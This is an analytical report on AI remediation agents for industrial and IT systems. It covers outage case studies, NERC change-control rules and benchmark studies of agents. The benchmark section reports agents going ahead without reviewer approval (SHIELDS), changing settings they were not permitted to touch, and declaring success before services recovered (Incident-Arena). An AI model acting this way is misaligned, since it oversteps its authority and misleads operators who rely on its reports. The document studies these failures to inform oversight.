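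The weakness was that the test differed from the live system, as it does on a bench where a simulated valve closes instantly. This is the closest of the three analogies to plant control, because many operators' screens are Windows computers. Stouffer and colleagues warn that malware protection installed without enough testing can stop a control system from taking necessary actions.

Early on 18 September 2025, Nokia upgraded a firewall as a contractor for Optus, an Australian phone company. The upgrade disrupted only calls to triple zero, the emergency number, because ordinary calls took another route. An independent review by Kerry Schott, a business executive, found that Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions and that Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls, according to RNZ. About 75% of more than 600 emergency calls failed, according to Information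 Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*, and Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports two related deaths.

Mobile phones should be able to make an emergency call over a rival's network when their own is down. During the Rogers outage, the radio masts stayed on although the core network had failed, so many phones did not switch. TelSoc reports that phones also failed to switch properly during the Optus outage, and that Schott thought the problem might affect the whole industry. Backups in a plant can have the same weakness if they respond only to a complete failure. For example, a controller that still responds on its network but sends stale readings may not trigger the standby.

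### What earlier successes had proved

Rogers had rated the start of its upgrade as high risk. It rated later phases as medium and the sixth as low, because its risk algorithm lowered the rating when earlier phases had succeeded. The low rating meant that staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory, examine it more closely or get higher-level approval. Xona Partners found that the low rating went against industry practice, under which a change to routing filters counts as high risk even if earlier changes succeeded.

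Five clean phases were weak evidence in any case. If every phase had the same chance p of failing, the chance of five successes in a row would be

(1 − p)⁵

If each phase had a 45% chance of failing, five successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard Rogers could not have ruled out a failure rate that high. Even this calculation overstates what the earlier successes showed, because it treats the phases as repetitions of the same change. The sixth phase removed a filter, and success at other tasks was little evidence of what would happen without it.

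CrowdStrike had a similar run of successes. Converge Digest's *Crowdstrike posts Root Cause Analysis on July 19th Incident* (2024) reports that the company added the new type of detection rule in February 2024 and released content for it in March and April without a comparable failure. CrowdStrike's later repair suggests why those releases worked. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024), the checking program now accepts only a wildcard, a rule that matches anything, in the 21st field. A wildcard is harmless there because the software doesn't need to look up the missing value. If the spring releases had wildcards in that field, they could have succeeded any number of times without testing the faulty part.

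TelSoc reports that Optus had also assessed its upgrade as low risk. On the pipeline, 41 valve closures without a rupture made the next one look routine. Upstream pressure had passed 1,000 pounds per square inch in 13 of those closures, with a highest reading of 1,339. The controllers had been relying on a safety margin whose size they did not know. An agent that earned wider authority through its number of successful changes would risk the same error sooner, because it could complete a hundred easy changes in a week.

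### Noticing, diagnosing and undoing

The six cases differ a good deal in where the time went.

| Case | What alerted people | Time to recover | What undoing the change could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellingham | Log errors, then a failed pump command | 38 minutes from the first errors, for the computers | Restored the computers after the pipe had burst |
| Hatch | The reactor tripped | 48 hours | Could not replace the lost water |
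| Triton | Two trips, about two months apart | About two months from the first trip to discovery | A full program reload erased the altered code |
| Rogers | The core network failed within two minutes | About 26 hours | Useful only once engineers knew which change to undo |
| CrowdStrike | Computers crashed and kept restarting | 10 days, for about 99% of them | Could not reach computers stuck in a restart loop |
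| Optus | Customers rang the call centres | About 13 hours | Apparently ended the failure |

Rogers knew at once that its network was down but took about 14 hours to find out why. Its engineers normally reached the routers through the network that had just failed, so they could not read the error logs, and technicians had to travel to the equipment. Many staff also had only Rogers phones, so nearly five hours into the outage the company sent competitors' SIM cards to remote sites so they could communicate.

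Rogers had also made several changes in the same maintenance window. The response team suspected two of them, and technicians first concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, but the deleted filter belonged to the routers that were flooding them. Xona Partners therefore advises operators to limit the number of changes in one window. If an agent installed twenty fixes overnight and something failed, the morning shift would have twenty possible causes to investigate, unless the agent had spaced out the fixes and checked the system after each one.

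Routers of this type can automatically return to their previous configuration if an engineer loses contact before confirming a change. Rogers had not switched this feature on, and Xona Partners is unsure whether it would have helped with the filter. When restoring the network, Rogers let phones reconnect gradually, because millions trying at once could have overloaded it again. Similarly, a stopped process in a plant may need to be restarted in a particular order, even after the old configuration is restored.

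Optus had the opposite problem. Its change was probably easy to reverse, but the company's measurements looked normal. Its chief executive said that Optus did not specifically monitor emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. The Edge Singapore adds that automated checks should have caught the failure within minutes, and that senior teams were unaware of it for more than 13 hours even though customers had told the call centres early in the day. Total traffic was the wrong thing to measure because ordinary calls had been rerouted automatically. The equivalent mistake in a plant would be to check after a patch that a controller is online but not that it can still close the valve.

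CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) measures recovery by comparing the number of its Windows sensors online on 29 July with the number before the update, and notes that the count normally varies by about 1% from week to week. By that measure, the fleet was back to normal after ten days. The count does not show when the hospitals and airlines that used those computers resumed normal operations.

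In Bellingham, 18 minutes passed between the first errors and the rupture. The administrator could have used that time to follow a simple rule: if the system misbehaves after a change, undo the change first and then look for the cause. Instead, he checked his own work, found no mistake and left. Software could follow this rule more consistently than a person who believes he made no mistake, but only if it monitored the right signal, which in this case was the lengthening gap between readings. The rule would not have helped at Hatch, where the reactor needed water within minutes regardless of what anyone did to the office computer.

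### What the incident record leaves out

None of these investigations reports how many changes went well. Suppose a plant has four outages in a year, two of them after a change. If its engineers made 500 changes that year, 0.4% were followed by an outage; if they made 50, 4% were. The four incident reports would be the same in either case, so the failure rate cannot be calculated from them. The Rogers case comes closest to providing a count, with one failure in six phases, but the regulator ordered a review of that upgrade only because a phase failed.

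Near misses are also missing from the record. Bayview's inlet valve had been closing on high pressure since December when federal inspectors visited Olympic in March 1999. The inspectors identified no abnormal operations because Olympic had documented none. The 41 closures became public because the pipe later burst.

When investigators mistake the cause of a failure, the record can miss harmful changes or blame harmless ones. If the Triton intruders had written better code, the June shutdown might still be recorded as a mechanical fault. People also suspect a change made just before an outage, whether or not it was responsible, and at Bellingham the timing was most of the evidence. Outsiders cannot always check the reasoning, because published reports may leave out details. The public version of the Rogers review omits the identity of the change tickets and much of the routing detail.

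The record also omits plants that were harmed because their owners put off a change. Those cases appear as cyberattacks or equipment failures, so a reader who looked only at failed changes would conclude that leaving systems alone is safe.

People decided on all six changes, and none involved an AI remediation agent, although Rogers had left the risk rating to an algorithm. AI agents have caused incidents, but mostly in other settings, and those incidents need separate treatment. The older cases are relevant to agents mainly because they show what the people involved could have known. The engineer at Hatch had no checklist stating that the office computer could write to the control system, and an agent working from the same documents would have had no better reason to stop.

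## What do change rules require, and can they authorise a machine?

A change rule requires a plant's owner to decide who may approve a change, what to test beforehand and what to check afterwards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets detailed change rules for the North American power grid in its mandatory standards. These standards take effect in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) series includes CIP-010, which covers changes to computer systems, and CIP-007, which sets the timetable for patches.

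Both standards apply to systems classed as high impact, which are mainly at large control centres, or medium impact, such as those at major power stations and substations. Utilities with only low-impact systems are exempt, as are nuclear plant systems covered by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cybersecurity rules. Water works, pipelines and factories can use the standards only as a model.

### Version 4: start from a list

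NERC's *CIP-010-4*, the version now in force, is built on a record called a baseline. For each device or group of devices, the owner lists the operating system or firmware, the commercial and open-source software, any custom software, the open network ports and the security patches. A change that departs from this list brings six duties:

1. Work out beforehand which required security controls the change could affect. A security control is a protection such as a firewall rule, a password policy or a malware scanner. The required ones come from CIP-007 and from CIP-005, which covers the network perimeter.
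2. On high-impact systems, test the change first where technically feasible, and record how any test system differs from the live one.
3. Check that new software comes from the supplier it claims to come from and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier offers a way to do so.
4. Authorise the change and document it.
5. Afterwards, verify that the controls identified in step 1 still work, and record the results.
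6. Update the baseline within 30 days.

The owner of a high-impact system must also check for changes from the baseline at least every 35 days and investigate any that were unauthorised. These checks should find a network port that an engineer opened and forgot to close, though this could take up to five weeks.

NERC's example of good evidence is a change request approved by "the individual or group with the authority to authorize the change". Version 4 doesn't forbid an owner from approving a class of changes in advance, but it was evidently written for a person approving one change at a time.

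### Version 5: authorise what alters a control

The baseline works badly with virtual machines, computers that exist as software on shared hardware. A virtual machine can sit unused as a file for months. When it starts, another system can hold it on an isolated part of the network, check it against an administrator's policy (a minimum patch level, for example) and install whatever is missing before letting it join the live network. Under version 4, each such start could require the owner to update a baseline within 30 days. For version 5, NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) concludes that authorising the change is a security objective but this record-keeping is not.

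NERC's *CIP-010-5* therefore drops the mandatory baseline, although owners may keep one. The owner must authorise changes that alter the behaviour of the security controls required by CIP-005 or CIP-007. On high-impact systems, the owner must test such a change before making it, either on a test system as similar as possible to the live one or on the live system in a way that limits harm. The standard keeps the check on the software's source. As part of the change, the owner must verify that the altered controls still work. If they don't, NERC's drafting team expects the owner to fix the problem before closing the change.

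Owners no longer have to work out in advance which controls a change could affect. This duty disappeared along with the baseline because, according to the NERC team, it cannot be met when a machine patches itself at start-up. Its removal is a real loss. At the Hatch nuclear plant, nobody had worked out what the update to an office computer could affect, and the reactor tripped. Version 4 requires this step only for security controls, so it might not have helped there, but an owner who brings in an agent would benefit from keeping the step voluntarily and extending it to the physical process.

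CIP-010 also excludes some small changes. It covers an administrator changing the password policy, but not a user changing a password. It covers changes to how anti-malware software updates itself or raises alerts, but not the regular updates to its detection signatures. CrowdStrike's faulty file was a routine update to detection rules, so an owner could probably have classed it as a signature update and installed it without authorisation under CIP-010. NERC's *CIP-007-7* would still have applied, because it requires owners to have a process for testing and installing signatures.

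### When version 5 takes effect

FERC (2026) approved version 5 in Order No. 919, issued on 19 March 2026, as part of a package of 11 revised standards. The order took effect on 26 May. Under NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024), the standards become mandatory on the first day of the first calendar quarter starting at least 24 months after that date, which is 1 July 2028. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the rules, gives the same date in its *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026), as does Ontario's grid operator, IESO, in its *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026).

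Owners can switch to version 5 earlier, on 1 January 2027, 1 July 2027 or 1 January 2028. The plan sets these dates 6, 12 and 18 months after the order, by the same method. An owner that chooses one must follow the old standards until that date and notify its regional body within 15 days after it. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026) announces a NERC webinar on the revised standards for 7 December, followed by four days of private sessions with individual companies, with early adoption among the topics.

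### Emergencies and the 35-day cycle

Version 5 sets no deadline for authorising a change. NERC's drafting team deliberately left one out so that an owner who must act at once to keep the grid reliable does not break the rule by making the change before authorising it. The owner must still authorise it afterwards. The team also chose not to define an emergency.

This could suit an agent that isolates a compromised device at 3 a.m. and leaves the decision for an engineer to review at 8. But if the engineer then refuses approval, the only remedy is to reverse the change, if that is still possible. The standard does not define an emergency, so the owner needs to define one before the agent starts work. Otherwise the agent in effect decides when it may act without prior approval.

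The exception to testing on high-impact systems is narrower and applies only during a "CIP Exceptional Circumstance". NERC's glossary defines this to include a risk of injury or death, an imminent equipment failure and a cyber incident that requires emergency assistance. A newly published flaw that nobody has yet exploited on the owner's system would not obviously qualify, even if the patch is urgent. An agent at a large control centre might therefore be allowed to get authorisation late but still have to test the patch before installing it.

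NERC's *CIP-007-6*, now in force, requires the owner to check at least every 35 days whether newly released security patches apply to its systems. Within 35 days of completing that check, the owner must install each applicable patch, or else write a dated mitigation plan or revise an existing one. The revised standard keeps both deadlines.

These two periods add up, so if a vendor releases a patch the day after an evaluation, the owner may have about 70 days before it must do anything. That is far longer than CISA's three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws, or the median of 24 days before a public exploit appears. Even after 70 days, a written plan is enough. The plan needs a timeframe, but NERC sets no maximum.

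An agent could cut the evaluation from weeks to hours. The standard allows this, since NERC accepts an evaluation that someone else conducts on the owner's behalf, and it accepts exports from automated patching tools as proof of installation. NERC is stricter about delay, because only the CIP Senior Manager (a designated senior official) or that manager's delegate may approve a revised plan or an extension. However, CIP-010 does not name who must approve the change itself.

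### "Authorizing systems to automate changes"

NERC lists "Change records authorizing systems to automate changes to Applicable Systems" among its examples of evidence that an owner has authorised a change. Applicable systems are the computers that the requirement covers. This example is the closest the standard comes to standing authorisation, or advance approval for a defined class of changes.

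An owner who wants to use an agent has a reasonable case, because the passage doesn't restrict what kind of system may make the changes. NERC told FERC in its *Errata and Supplemental Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) that the revised standards focus on what owners must achieve and leave the method to them, and that owners could authorise intended changes "in a forward-looking manner". Other examples in version 5 also accept automation at later steps, so on paper a machine could make a change, check it and produce the evidence. Logs from systems that automatically correct deviations in security controls can serve as evidence of testing, and system-generated records can show that the controls still work.

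The first argument against is that the passage is only an example of evidence, while the requirement itself is to "authorize changes". NERC's *Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* (2024), a draft guide for auditors, warns that following its examples does not necessarily amount to compliance, because compliance depends on the standard's own language. It directs auditors to confirm that the owner has a documented process for authorising changes and uses it, but gives no test for how broad an authorisation may be.

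NERC's own example of forward-looking authorisation is also much narrower than an agent. Its petition describes a virtual machine that receives its patches automatically when it starts. An administrator has already set the policy and a vendor has already written the patch, so someone could have listed the changes in advance, even though nobody knows when the machine will start. With an agent that diagnoses a fault and writes its own fix, the owner may know exactly when it will act but not what it will do.

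Three possible change records show how far the passage might stretch:

- "The patch server may install operating-system patches from this vendor, once they have passed this test, whenever a virtual machine starts."
- "The agent may block any one of these 40 connections for up to an hour."
- "The agent may make any change needed to remove a vulnerability."

The patch server closely matches the drafters' example. The agent with 40 connections goes further, because it chooses when to act and which connection to block, but an engineer could review all 40 blocks beforehand. The limit of one block at a time is essential, because two blocks that are harmless separately might together cut off both sources of a reading that a controller needs. Forty connections make 780 pairs, and if the agent could block them in any combination, there would be 2⁴⁰ possibilities, more than a trillion.

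Permission to make any necessary change states a purpose but doesn't identify a particular change. It would also undermine other parts of the standard. Owners of high-impact systems must still check for unauthorised changes every 35 days, but that check would miss the agent's mistakes if everything the agent did counted as authorised. Verifying the source of software would also become much less useful, because it would confirm only that the code came from the agent, not from a vendor that had presumably tested it.

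Version 5 is better read as letting an owner authorise a machine to make changes that somebody has specified in advance. It leaves open whether an owner may authorise an agent that devises its own changes. An owner who reads it as allowing this risks an auditor disagreeing.

For high-impact systems, the testing requirement may matter more than the disputed passage, because each change must be tested even when one authorisation covers many. If an agent writes a new fix every night, each fix must be tested on a system that resembles the live one. Medium-impact systems have no such requirement, so the breadth of the authorisation matters more for them.

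Elsewhere in the package, NERC proposed letting owners excuse themselves, without reporting it, from certain requirements that their equipment could not meet. FERC accepted the exception but found that audits alone gave too little oversight. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria, to require owners to report each use and to send FERC an annual summary. FERC imposed no comparable reporting duty for standing authorisations, so an auditor may be the first outsider to learn that a utility has given one to an agent.

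### The rule protects the firewall, not the pump

Suppose the tank and pump from the water testbed supplied cooling water at a large power station. An engineer who raised the level at which the inlet valve closes would be changing the plant, but version 5 would not require anyone to authorise the change, because it does not alter a firewall, password policy or malware scanner.

Swapping rules 3 and 4, which lets the pump run dry, is harder to classify. The engineer has to load a new program, and NERC lists software updates among the changes that may alter a security control. The owner defines whether this one does. Version 4 was somewhat more likely to cover the swap, because its baseline included custom software.

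Even if the owner authorised the new program under version 5, the required test would not reveal the fault. Both that test and the verification afterwards are meant to ensure that the change doesn't weaken the security controls. The swapped program would pass both, and then the first tank would run low.

Other standards cover some process settings. One is PRC-024-4, on the frequency and voltage protection settings of generators, which ReliabilityFirst lists as enforceable from 1 October 2026. ReliabilityFirst also describes a checklist that the Michigan utility DTE uses to screen power plant changes for their effects on reliability, security and compliance together. According to NERC's drafting team, many utilities already go beyond the minimum by sending any change that affects a high- or medium-impact system through their change process.

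An owner who introduces an agent should do the same. If the agent needs approval only for what CIP-010 covers, it will be freest to change trigger levels, where a mistake affects the machinery most directly, and least free to change firewalls.

### Three other ways to sort changes

Other regulators have also had to decide which changes can go ahead without their approval. US nuclear regulation does it by effect. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner of a nuclear plant may change the plant or its procedures, as its safety analysis report describes them, without first obtaining a licence amendment. That freedom ends if the change requires new technical specifications (the operating limits in the licence) or would do any of the following:

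1. more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the report has evaluated
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
3. more than minimally increase the consequences of an evaluated accident
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
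7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report used to establish the plant's safety

For each change it evaluates, the owner must keep a written explanation of why none of the eight criteria applies and send the regulator a summary at least every two years. The size of the edit does not matter. A one-line change to software that runs in several backup channels could meet the sixth criterion, because all the channels might then fail together, whereas the report had assumed that only one would.

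These criteria would be good questions to ask about an agent's proposals at any hazardous plant, but they depend on the safety report. "A different type of accident" means little unless somebody has listed the accidents already considered, and most water works and factories have nothing as thorough. The report also has to describe the right equipment. If Hatch's report didn't mention the office computer, a reviewer might have approved the update without a full evaluation.

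The process safety rule from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, covers sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals (29 CFR 1910.119). Before changing chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, except for like-for-like replacements, the owner must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. It must also inform and train affected workers before the process restarts. The owner can approve the change without going to OSHA.

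A "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as one that "satisfies the design specification", is exempt from review. This definition is fairly clear for a valve, whose specification gives its size, material and pressure rating, but much less clear for software. A new controller of the same model, with the same firmware and program, is a replacement in kind. A patched version of the firmware might be one if the specification said only that the controller must run the program, but almost any change would satisfy a specification that loose. OSHA's own non-mandatory guidance counts "computer program revisions and changes in alarms and interlocks" among equipment changes. An agent should therefore not be able to avoid review by describing a patch as a replacement in kind.

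The table applies the three rules for industrial sites to the same changes. It assumes that the nuclear plant's safety report describes the equipment. The entries are interpretations of the rules, not regulators' decisions.

| Change | CIP-010-5 | 10 CFR 50.59 | OSHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a failed controller with an identical one | Probably no authorisation needed | No regulator's approval | Exempt |
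| Install new firmware | Owner authorises if it alters a security control | Owner evaluates; regulator approves if a criterion is met | Owner's change process, unless it satisfies the specification |
| Raise the level at which a valve closes | Usually outside the rule | Owner evaluates; regulator approves if a criterion or an operating limit is affected | Owner's change process |
| Block a network connection | Owner authorises | Owner evaluates if a safety function depends on it | Owner's change process if the chemical process depends on it |

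Medical devices offer the closest precedent for standing authorisation. A manufacturer of AI software that reads scans, for example, may want to retrain it after it goes on sale. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application each time.

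The FDA's guidance recommends that a manufacturer's plan describe the modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each one, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan might allow retraining on images from a new model of scanner, provided that the new version finds at least as many tumours as the old one on a fixed set of test images. The software may install some modifications automatically. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

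This shows that a regulator can approve machine-made changes before they exist, provided it has a description specific enough to test and a pass mark set beforehand. The patch server's change record and the list of 40 connections could meet that standard, but permission to make any necessary change could not.

The case for an industrial agent is weaker than the comparison with medical devices suggests, for two reasons. The FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan independently, while a utility writes its own change records. A manufacturer can also run a new version on thousands of stored scans before any patient depends on it, but a plant's owner has no store of past floods and pump failures for testing a new control program.

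### What governments advise about AI

None of these rules was written for general-purpose AI agents, and the newer documents that do address AI are mostly advisory. The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) from CISA and its partners urges caution with AI that acts on its own. It sets out four principles: understand AI and its risks, consider whether a particular use in OT is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. People remain responsible for safety. An owner following the guidance would need a way to switch the AI off and keep the plant running without it.

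In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from several countries followed with joint guidance on AI agents in general. They advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, give agents narrow privileges and require human approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The guidance partly fills the gap NERC left around emergencies, but each plant's engineers must still work out which actions are high-impact, because the same firewall rule can be harmless at one site and stop a pump at another.

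NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. It treats AI mainly as an aid to control room staff, who remain responsible for decisions. However, it is about operating the grid, and a tool that forecasts demand for operators raises different questions from an agent that changes the forecasting computer's settings. The paper is not a standard, so it does not change what CIP-010 allows.

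The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage the system's risks, build in logging and design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign that oversight to competent people. The Act does not require a person to approve each action. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

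Even then, they may not apply to a remediation agent. According to the Act's introductory recitals, which guide its interpretation, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. An agent that adjusts pressure limits to protect a water main would therefore probably be high-risk, while one that only installs security patches might not be. Yet the restart triggered by a patch could stop the same pump. NERC's rule, by contrast, covers the patch but may not cover the change to the pressure limit.

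## What can remediation agents do today, and how do they fail?

NERC's rules leave open whether a utility may authorise an agent that devises its own changes. The case for authorising one depends on how well such agents work, and most of the evidence comes from computer systems that don't control machinery.

### An agent that restarts water tanks

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes the test that comes closest to a real plant, run at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The researchers built a software replica of a small control network with three supervisory computers (two operator screens and an engineering workstation), two PLCs and two water tanks. An attacker starts in the office network and tries to reach a tank through one of the supervisory computers. The defending agent has to stop the attack by restarting equipment.

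Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six packet counts: one for all traffic between the network's segments, one for each supervisory computer's traffic with the office network, and one for each PLC's traffic with the supervisory computers. It cannot see the attacker, so it uses these counts to choose one of seven actions: do nothing, reset one of the three supervisory computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and gives it new credentials and a new network address, which locks the attacker out.

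To learn how attacks show up in those counts, Le and Stadler ran the replica for 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, about 14 days. They measured how the counts vary with the attacker's latest action alone. Measuring every combination of network state and defensive action would have been ideal, but with 52,500 combinations and about 2,000 measurements for each, it would have taken a century.

The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about the complete state of the network, for example that the attacker controls the workstation and both tanks are normal. Every period, the agent moves each guess forward one step and favours those that fit the new packet counts. If 400 of the 500 guesses place the attacker on the workstation, the agent assigns that an 80% probability. A small neural network, trained by trial and error in a fast simulation, then picks an action.

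The training objective was to minimize total penalty points. A corrupted tank process adds 10 points per period. A compromised supervisory computer adds 1.5 points, or 3.5 once the attacker has learned how it controls the PLCs. Resetting a computer adds 2 points, and resetting a tank process adds 3. An agent that looked only one period ahead would therefore reset a tank process whenever it estimated the chance of corruption at above 30%, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. One of the study's baselines works much like this.

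Le and Stadler tested the agent against three attackers: one that heads straight for the tanks, one that explores first, and one that avoids recently reset equipment. Against all three, the agent with 500 guesses performed better than two versions that worked directly from recent packet counts. In simulation it also beat the threshold baseline. It performed nearly as well as an idealised agent that could see the true state of the network, though it did less well on the replica than in the simulation where it had trained.

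That result depends on information a plant would not have. To update its guesses, the agent needs a model of what the attacker will do next, and Pogorelec points out that the version that nearly matched the idealised agent had a description of the attacker it faced. Training and testing used the same three attackers. Le and Stadler did not study other networks or kinds of attack.

They also left operational safety to future work. Their model deducts 3 points for restarting a tank process, whether the tank is half full or about to overflow, and assumes the process is back to normal one step later. A real PLC might restart with an outdated trigger level, or not restart at all. The published totals combine attack damage with restart penalties, so readers can't tell how often the agent restarted healthy equipment, which is the first number a plant manager would want.

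### Repairing ordinary computers

Researchers have tested language-model agents mostly on ordinary servers, which plants also use for SCADA.

*SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of four agents on bringing Linux servers into line with the US defence department's security checklists. One agent sorts the findings from a security scan, a second proposes and makes each fix, and the other two review it. A new scan then checks whether the server passes. With the best of six AI models, the team fixed 110 of 150 findings (73%) on the virtual machine with the most findings. On the machine with the fewest, no model fixed more than 36%. Hamara and colleagues suggest that the machine with the most findings had more easy, mechanical faults, such as wrong file permissions. If so, the success rate depends on the mix of faults as well as on the agent.

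A server can stop doing its job even when a scan shows that a setting is right, and Hamara and colleagues did not count harmful side effects. They instruct the agent that looks for damage to confirm that critical services such as remote login and the firewall are running, and not to object if less critical ones restart. On a SCADA server, that check could pass while the control application was down. They plan to add reviewers that consider what software a machine is meant to run, along with a formal rollback system.

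*SHIELDS* describes approval by both reviewers as a condition for making a fix, but the agent that makes the fixes is instructed to proceed with its best plan after three rejections, so it can go ahead without their approval.

Repairing a live cloud service is a harder test, because the service has to recover while people are using it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in working copies of business software and gave ten AI agents up to an hour for each repair, with 3,000 attempts across 20 tasks. To pass, an agent had to restore the service under continuing traffic, make a repair that survived a restart or a repeat of the original trigger, and stay within the settings the task allowed. By contrast, ITBench, an older benchmark, counts a fault as fixed when its alert clears.

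The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference. Across eight models, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest, while the average cost of an attempt more than doubled.

In 448 attempts, about 15% of the total, the agent failed and had made a change to a setting that the task did not allow. Most of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault. Fu and colleagues kept the instructions short and hid the checks, so some agents may not have known which settings were off limits. An agent in a plant could easily be in the same position, as the engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant was.

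Agents also had trouble judging when to stop. They carried out every step of the correct repair in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of those attempts still failed. About half of the 672 failed only because the agent reported success before the service had recovered. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, sometimes because the agent pushed a setting it had already corrected past its limit. Agents passed 70% of the time when they left the system alone after a complete repair, and 53% of the time when they kept making changes.

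*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conditions closer to a real shift. It introduced about 60 overlapping faults in an hour and started the agent every two minutes to check the alerts and act. Each fault disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes, whether or not the agent had repaired it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts correctly and locating faults. In the main runs, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. Agents facing one fault at a time on the SREGym benchmark repair up to 78.5%.

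Tian and colleagues deliberately made the schedule harsher than a normal hour and used inexpensive models on a budget of less than $8 a run, so the 2.4% is not a forecast for a plant. Their comparison with doing nothing is more useful. In 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, users got worse service than in a run with the same faults and no intervention. The worst combination increased degraded traffic by half. One of the seven was a fixed set of rules with no AI, so the problem is not limited to language models.

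### Simulated grids and real valves

Power grids are easier to simulate than most plants, because engineers can calculate how electricity will flow through a network if they know its lines and loads. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes language-model agents that use such calculations to correct overloads and voltage violations on standard test networks. One agent plans a series of actions, such as opening a switch or reducing a load, and another tries the plan in a simulation and undoes it if it fails. This catches plans that would not work according to the simulated physics, but not errors in the network model itself, such as a breaker shown as closed when it is open.

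Larger utilities can try several AI tools on their own testbeds, while smaller ones often buy a finished product and lack the freedom to experiment, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report on electricity transmission and distribution. Stewart and colleagues suggest that high-consequence actions, such as autonomous grid protection, may need a fallback and conditions for manual control.

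AI systems have run real equipment for long periods, but as controllers rather than as remediation agents. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its AI's recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling in Google's data centres by up to 40%. Two years later it let the AI control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible settings and chose settings that met a list of safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checked these settings before applying them, and operators could take back control at any time. DeepMind reported an average energy saving of about 30%.

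In early 2022 the Japanese control company Yokogawa and the chemical company now called ENEOS Materials let a learned controller adjust valves on a distillation column for 35 days. Operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not handle them. ENEOS Materials adopted the controller permanently in 2023, and the companies reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. DeepMind has also tested learned cooling control in two commercial facilities and reported savings of 9% and 13%. In 2025 Yokogawa announced several learned controllers at a Saudi Aramco gas plant.

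All of these controllers operate a plant without changing it. They do the same job every day, with plenty of data from previous days. Their record supports letting a learned system run a well-measured process, but gives little reason to let an agent rewrite the control program, where each repair may be the first of its kind.

| System | What stood in for the plant | What counted as success | Harm reported |
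|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controllers | A real plant or cooling system | Lower energy use under stable control | The companies mainly reported savings |
| Le and Stadler | Software tanks on a replica network | Low combined cost of attacks and resets | Resets, but only as part of the total cost |
| *Grid-Agent* | Calculated power flows | Violations cleared | Harm inside the simulation only |
| Hamara and colleagues | Nothing physical; virtual machines | The server passes a security scan | None counted |
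| Fu and colleagues | Nothing physical; live test services | The service recovers and the repair lasts | Unpermitted changes |
| Tian and colleagues | Nothing physical; live test services | Faults grouped, located and repaired | Worse service than with no action |

### A wrong diagnosis, or the wrong cure

Agents misdiagnose failures, as did the Bellingham administrator, who looked for the fault in the wrong place, and the Triton plant staff, who blamed a mechanical glitch. Fu and colleagues cite two benchmarks that ask models to find the cause of recorded failures. In one, the models named the right cause in 76% of cases, but their evidence fully supported the conclusion in only 38%. In the other, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. An engineer reading such a report will have trouble telling whether the diagnosis is sound or a lucky guess.

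Part of the difficulty is that alerts are often ambiguous. In the three applications Tian and colleagues used, between 39% and 76% of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault. Plants have the same problem. A falling level in the second tank could mean a failed pump, a closed valve, a leak or a bad sensor.

A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a correct repair. According to Fu and colleagues, models tested on a benchmark called R2Act chose an invalid recovery action in 39.5% to 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. In one of Tian and colleagues' runs, an agent identified the failing service, made two configuration changes that did nothing, proposed a patch that the system rejected, and only then rolled the service back. By then the fault was about to disappear anyway. In another benchmark that Fu and colleagues cite, which used live databases, human administrators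 safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

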